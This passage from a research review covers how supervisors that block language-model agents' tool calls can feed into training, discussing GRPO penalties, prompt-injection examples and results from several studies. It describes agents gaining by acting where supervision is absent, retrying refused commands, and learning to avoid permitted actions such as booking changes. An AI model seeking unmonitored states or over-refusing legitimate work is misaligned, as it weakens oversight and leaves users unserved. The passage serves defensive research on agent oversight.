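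This division still gives the agent a reason to avoid supervision. In Q-learning, a state's value is the value of its best action, so penalising the shortcut leaves the state's value at 10 as long as the good action remains available. In places the supervisor cannot monitor, the shortcut is still worth 12, so the agent gains by going there. To remove that incentive, the designer must extend supervision to those places or include the harm in the reward.

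## Are language-model agents trained this way?

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, short pieces of text that make other software send an email, issue a refund or run a command. A supervisor can check each call before it runs, as the rover's supervisor checks each movement. Researchers have built many such supervisors, but few studies use the supervisors' decisions to update the model's weights.

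### What a block looks like

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent handling an exchange for a shop. Text hidden in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card, a trick known as prompt injection. The agent proposes the charge, and the supervisor blocks it because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account.

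Usually nothing runs in place of the blocked call. The agent receives a refusal message as part of the conversation and writes another call. Apart from the message, this resembles the veto of Abel and colleagues, which leaves the agent in its current state to try again. Some supervisors also suggest a replacement. *MENTOR* (2026), for example, returns the passage of the manual that the call violated, along with a suggested call.

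### Adapting without retraining

A supervisor's refusal can change what the agent does next without changing its weights. The effect then lasts only as long as the conversation, and the agent may propose the same forbidden call when serving the next customer.

Even within a task, agents often fail to recover after a supervisor blocks an action. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer-service tasks. When the supervisor told the agents only that the call had not run, it stopped 983 calls, and the agents later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the blocked actions. When it named the violated rule and gave a hint, it stopped 719 calls, and the agents completed 9.1%. Some of the other blocked actions were forbidden under any circumstances, so the agents should not have completed all of them.

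*The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) found that supervisors intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but the agents' recovery rates ranged from 21% in simpler tasks to almost zero in complex retail tasks. Small models sometimes retry the same refused command, which *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) calls a "stubbornness loop". These studies used fairly small models, and stronger models may recover more often.

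Better feedback from the supervisor can help. In *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor is a language model that gives the agent feedback on why an action may be unsafe. This feedback reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks by about 10% under prompt injection. Mou and colleagues trained the supervisor with reinforcement learning but did not change the agent's weights.

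*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on tasks with a prescribed procedure. One supervisor blocked a forbidden call with a warning, but let it through if the agent repeated it exactly. This improved compliance in five of the models. Another supervisor ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and six of the seven models complied less under it than under the first.

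### How a block penalty enters group-based training

Researchers often train language-model agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a reward. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and many versions of GRPO also divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

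Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a refund that requires the customer's confirmation, and three succeed while one is blocked. If the reward is 1 for a success and −2 for a block, the average reward is 0.25.

| Attempt | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent asks for confirmation, then issues the refund | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | The same | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | The agent gives up | 0 | −0.25 |
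| D | The agent proposes the refund too early, meets a block, asks for confirmation and then issues the refund | −1 | −1.25 |

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) points out that basic GRPO computes one advantage for the whole attempt. Every step of attempt D therefore gets an advantage of −1.25, including the request for confirmation and the correct refund. If all four attempts begin by looking up the order, the effects on that step roughly cancel, because the advantages add up to zero. But only attempt D contains a recovery from a block, so training makes the agent less likely to recover.

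Scoring the steps separately avoids this. If the rewards depend only on success, the four attempts get 1, 1, 0 and 1, which gives attempt D an advantage of 0.25. If the penalty then applies only to the blocked call, that call gets 0.25 − 2 = −1.75 and the other steps keep their 0.25. Training then discourages the early refund and encourages the recovery.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) assigns penalties in this way and normalises them separately from the task reward, so that the task reward does not obscure them. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* instead compares actions that the agent took from the same state in different attempts.

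Rewards for individual steps can backfire, however. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a reward of 0.3 for looking up information. That reward produced only a small positive advantage, which a larger negative advantage from a failed task could outweigh. The method does not reward lookups because they do not distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

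Scoring each attempt relative to its group also changes how much the penalty's size matters. Suppose all four attempts fail and one is blocked, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −p. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.58 for each unblocked attempt and −1.73 for the blocked one, whatever the value of p. On a task the agent cannot yet solve, even a tiny penalty therefore provides the whole training signal, and the agent can improve its score by doing nothing. Li and Shi found that training with a penalty and no task reward reduced success to zero in every run.

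If all four attempts fail with one block each, their rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from them. Scoring whole attempts therefore works only if the agent sometimes avoids the block.

The agent did not write the refusal message, so training should not make that text more or less likely. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) excludes all tool output from the update for this reason. In the terms used for the rover, the record contains the proposed action, and the refusal is part of the next state.

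### Training on a supervisor's decisions

The closest match is *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), which uses a supervisor's decisions to train the agent it guards. The supervisor is a fixed program that checks tool calls against a written policy. The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempted banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes prompt injections.

Yu ran the training tasks with the supervisor off, then replayed the records through it to find calls it would have blocked. Yu trained the agent on pairs of attempts at the same task using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred attempts completed the task without a forbidden call. Yu cut off each rejected attempt immediately after its forbidden call.

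To find out whether the supervisor's decisions mattered, Yu also trained agents with other kinds of rejected attempts. The table shows how often each agent made a forbidden call in tests with the supervisor off.

| Rejected attempts | Share containing a forbidden call | Test runs with a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.2% |
| Failures without a forbidden call | 0% | 31.9% |
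| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Attempts the supervisor would have blocked | 100% | 10.3% |

The more often the rejected attempts contained a forbidden call, the better the agent learned to avoid such calls. Training on the supervisor's decisions also reduced successful attacks from 12.4% to 0.5% and raised task completion from 35.5% to 39.9%. When the supervisor was on, the share of runs in which it had to intervene fell from 39.2% to 8.8%.

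Cutting the record at the forbidden call may also have helped. In a single training run, cutting it at a random point instead left forbidden calls in 16.9% of test runs, compared with 9.2% when it was cut at the forbidden call, but this difference is uncertain. The agent also learned something more general than the rules of its training tasks. When Yu trained it only on banking and travel, the share of office-task runs with forbidden calls fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Most of the drop involved tools that the office and travel tasks share.

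Part of the improvement came from avoiding useful actions. The trained agent stopped creating calendar entries in the travel tasks, and its success on travel tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% to zero. In a separate airline benchmark, an agent trained on preference pairs changed no bookings in 60 simulated conversations. Yu concludes that the training data must show both permitted and forbidden uses of each guarded tool, although the agent stopped creating calendar entries even with such data.

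The supervisor's false alarms also affected the training data. It flagged 71 of the 570 successful training attempts, and in 26 of those it flagged the change the user had requested. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's successful attempts through the supervisor to find such errors before the agent learns from them.

Li and Shi train their agents online, using a rule engine that scores each action as the agent works. The engine penalises forbidden actions and gives a bonus for actions that meet a requirement. One rule penalises repeating a request straight after a refusal, which targets the retry loops described above. The agents also see a few demonstrations of correct behaviour, so that the training has something to reinforce.

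The method was tested with Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where agents work through a computer's command line. Agents trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on success alone. They also took about 13 productive actions per task, compared with 4, so they did not become safer by doing less. But both groups rarely solved a task, with success rates of 10% and 12%, so the result is weak evidence about agents that succeed more often.

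Elkoussy and Perez used their rules as a training reward as well as a supervisor. They trained Qwen3-4B with groups of 16 attempts. Half of the reward came from following the procedure, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference solution. On their full benchmark, the compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%. They did not test the three parts of the reward separately, so it is unknown how much the rules contributed. The tools were simple arithmetic functions, for which a program can generate exact rules.

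Other studies train the agent itself to refuse. Agarwal and colleagues have another language model compare every pair of finished attempts in a group of four. That model doesn't block any actions. The training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 0.18 to 0.09, but it made another model, Phi-4, more useful and somewhat less safe. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that training agents in a sandbox with simulated tools improved their resistance to attacks with little loss on harmless tasks.

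None of these experiments includes the full cycle of the Neural Simplex Architecture, in which a live supervisor blocks the agent's actions and the agent trains on those blocks as it works. Yu trained the main agents on runs recorded with the supervisor off, and some others also on runs recorded with it on. All of this training was offline, and Yu leaves online training against a live supervisor as an open question. Li and Shi train online, but their rule engine scores actions instead of blocking them.

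### Which results from robotics carry over?

Yu's results agree with the robotics experiments on several points. Training an agent on its own forbidden proposals makes them rarer, but 10.3% of runs still contained one, so the supervisor is still needed. The agent also learns the supervisor's mistakes.

The advice on what to record probably also applies to language-model agents. GRPO, like PPO, assumes that the model itself produced the recorded actions. Sankar and colleagues built an automatic search for permitted versions of blocked calls, and it found one for 88 of 252 calls with faulty details. Recording those corrections as the agent's own choices would create the mismatch that harmed PPO in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. An agent could still learn from the corrections by imitation.

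The safety guarantees are much weaker for language-model agents. The rover's supervisor can calculate a stopping distance, but nobody has a verified model of all the harm an email or a shell command might cause. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) therefore uses "certified" only for fixed rules or for risk limits under stated statistical assumptions. Sankar and colleagues prove that their supervisor applies its written policy correctly, and no forbidden call ran in their customer-service tests. The proof does not cover harmful text in the agent's replies. Attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of supervised customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% of unsupervised runs.

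A strict policy can also block most useful work. When Sankar and colleagues allowed agents only to read data, direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of runs instead of 57.9%, but agents completed 12.5% of legitimate tasks instead of 53.1%.

Software agents often have no equivalent of the rover's brake. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping halfway through a transaction may itself cause harm. Pandya, Bland and colleagues therefore trained a supervisor to choose a safe alternative (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025). They tested it on a simulated car that a language model steered from text descriptions. When the supervisor chose every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A supervisor that could only stop the car prevented more failures but did not help it reach the goal more often.

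Pandya and colleagues do not change the supervised agent's weights. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, which many kinds of software work lack. Shadow mode needs such a simulator too, to show what a blocked call would have done.

Penalties based on the size of a correction are also hard to apply to language-model agents. A designer can measure how far a proposed refund exceeds the limit, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between deleting a file and emailing it to a stranger.
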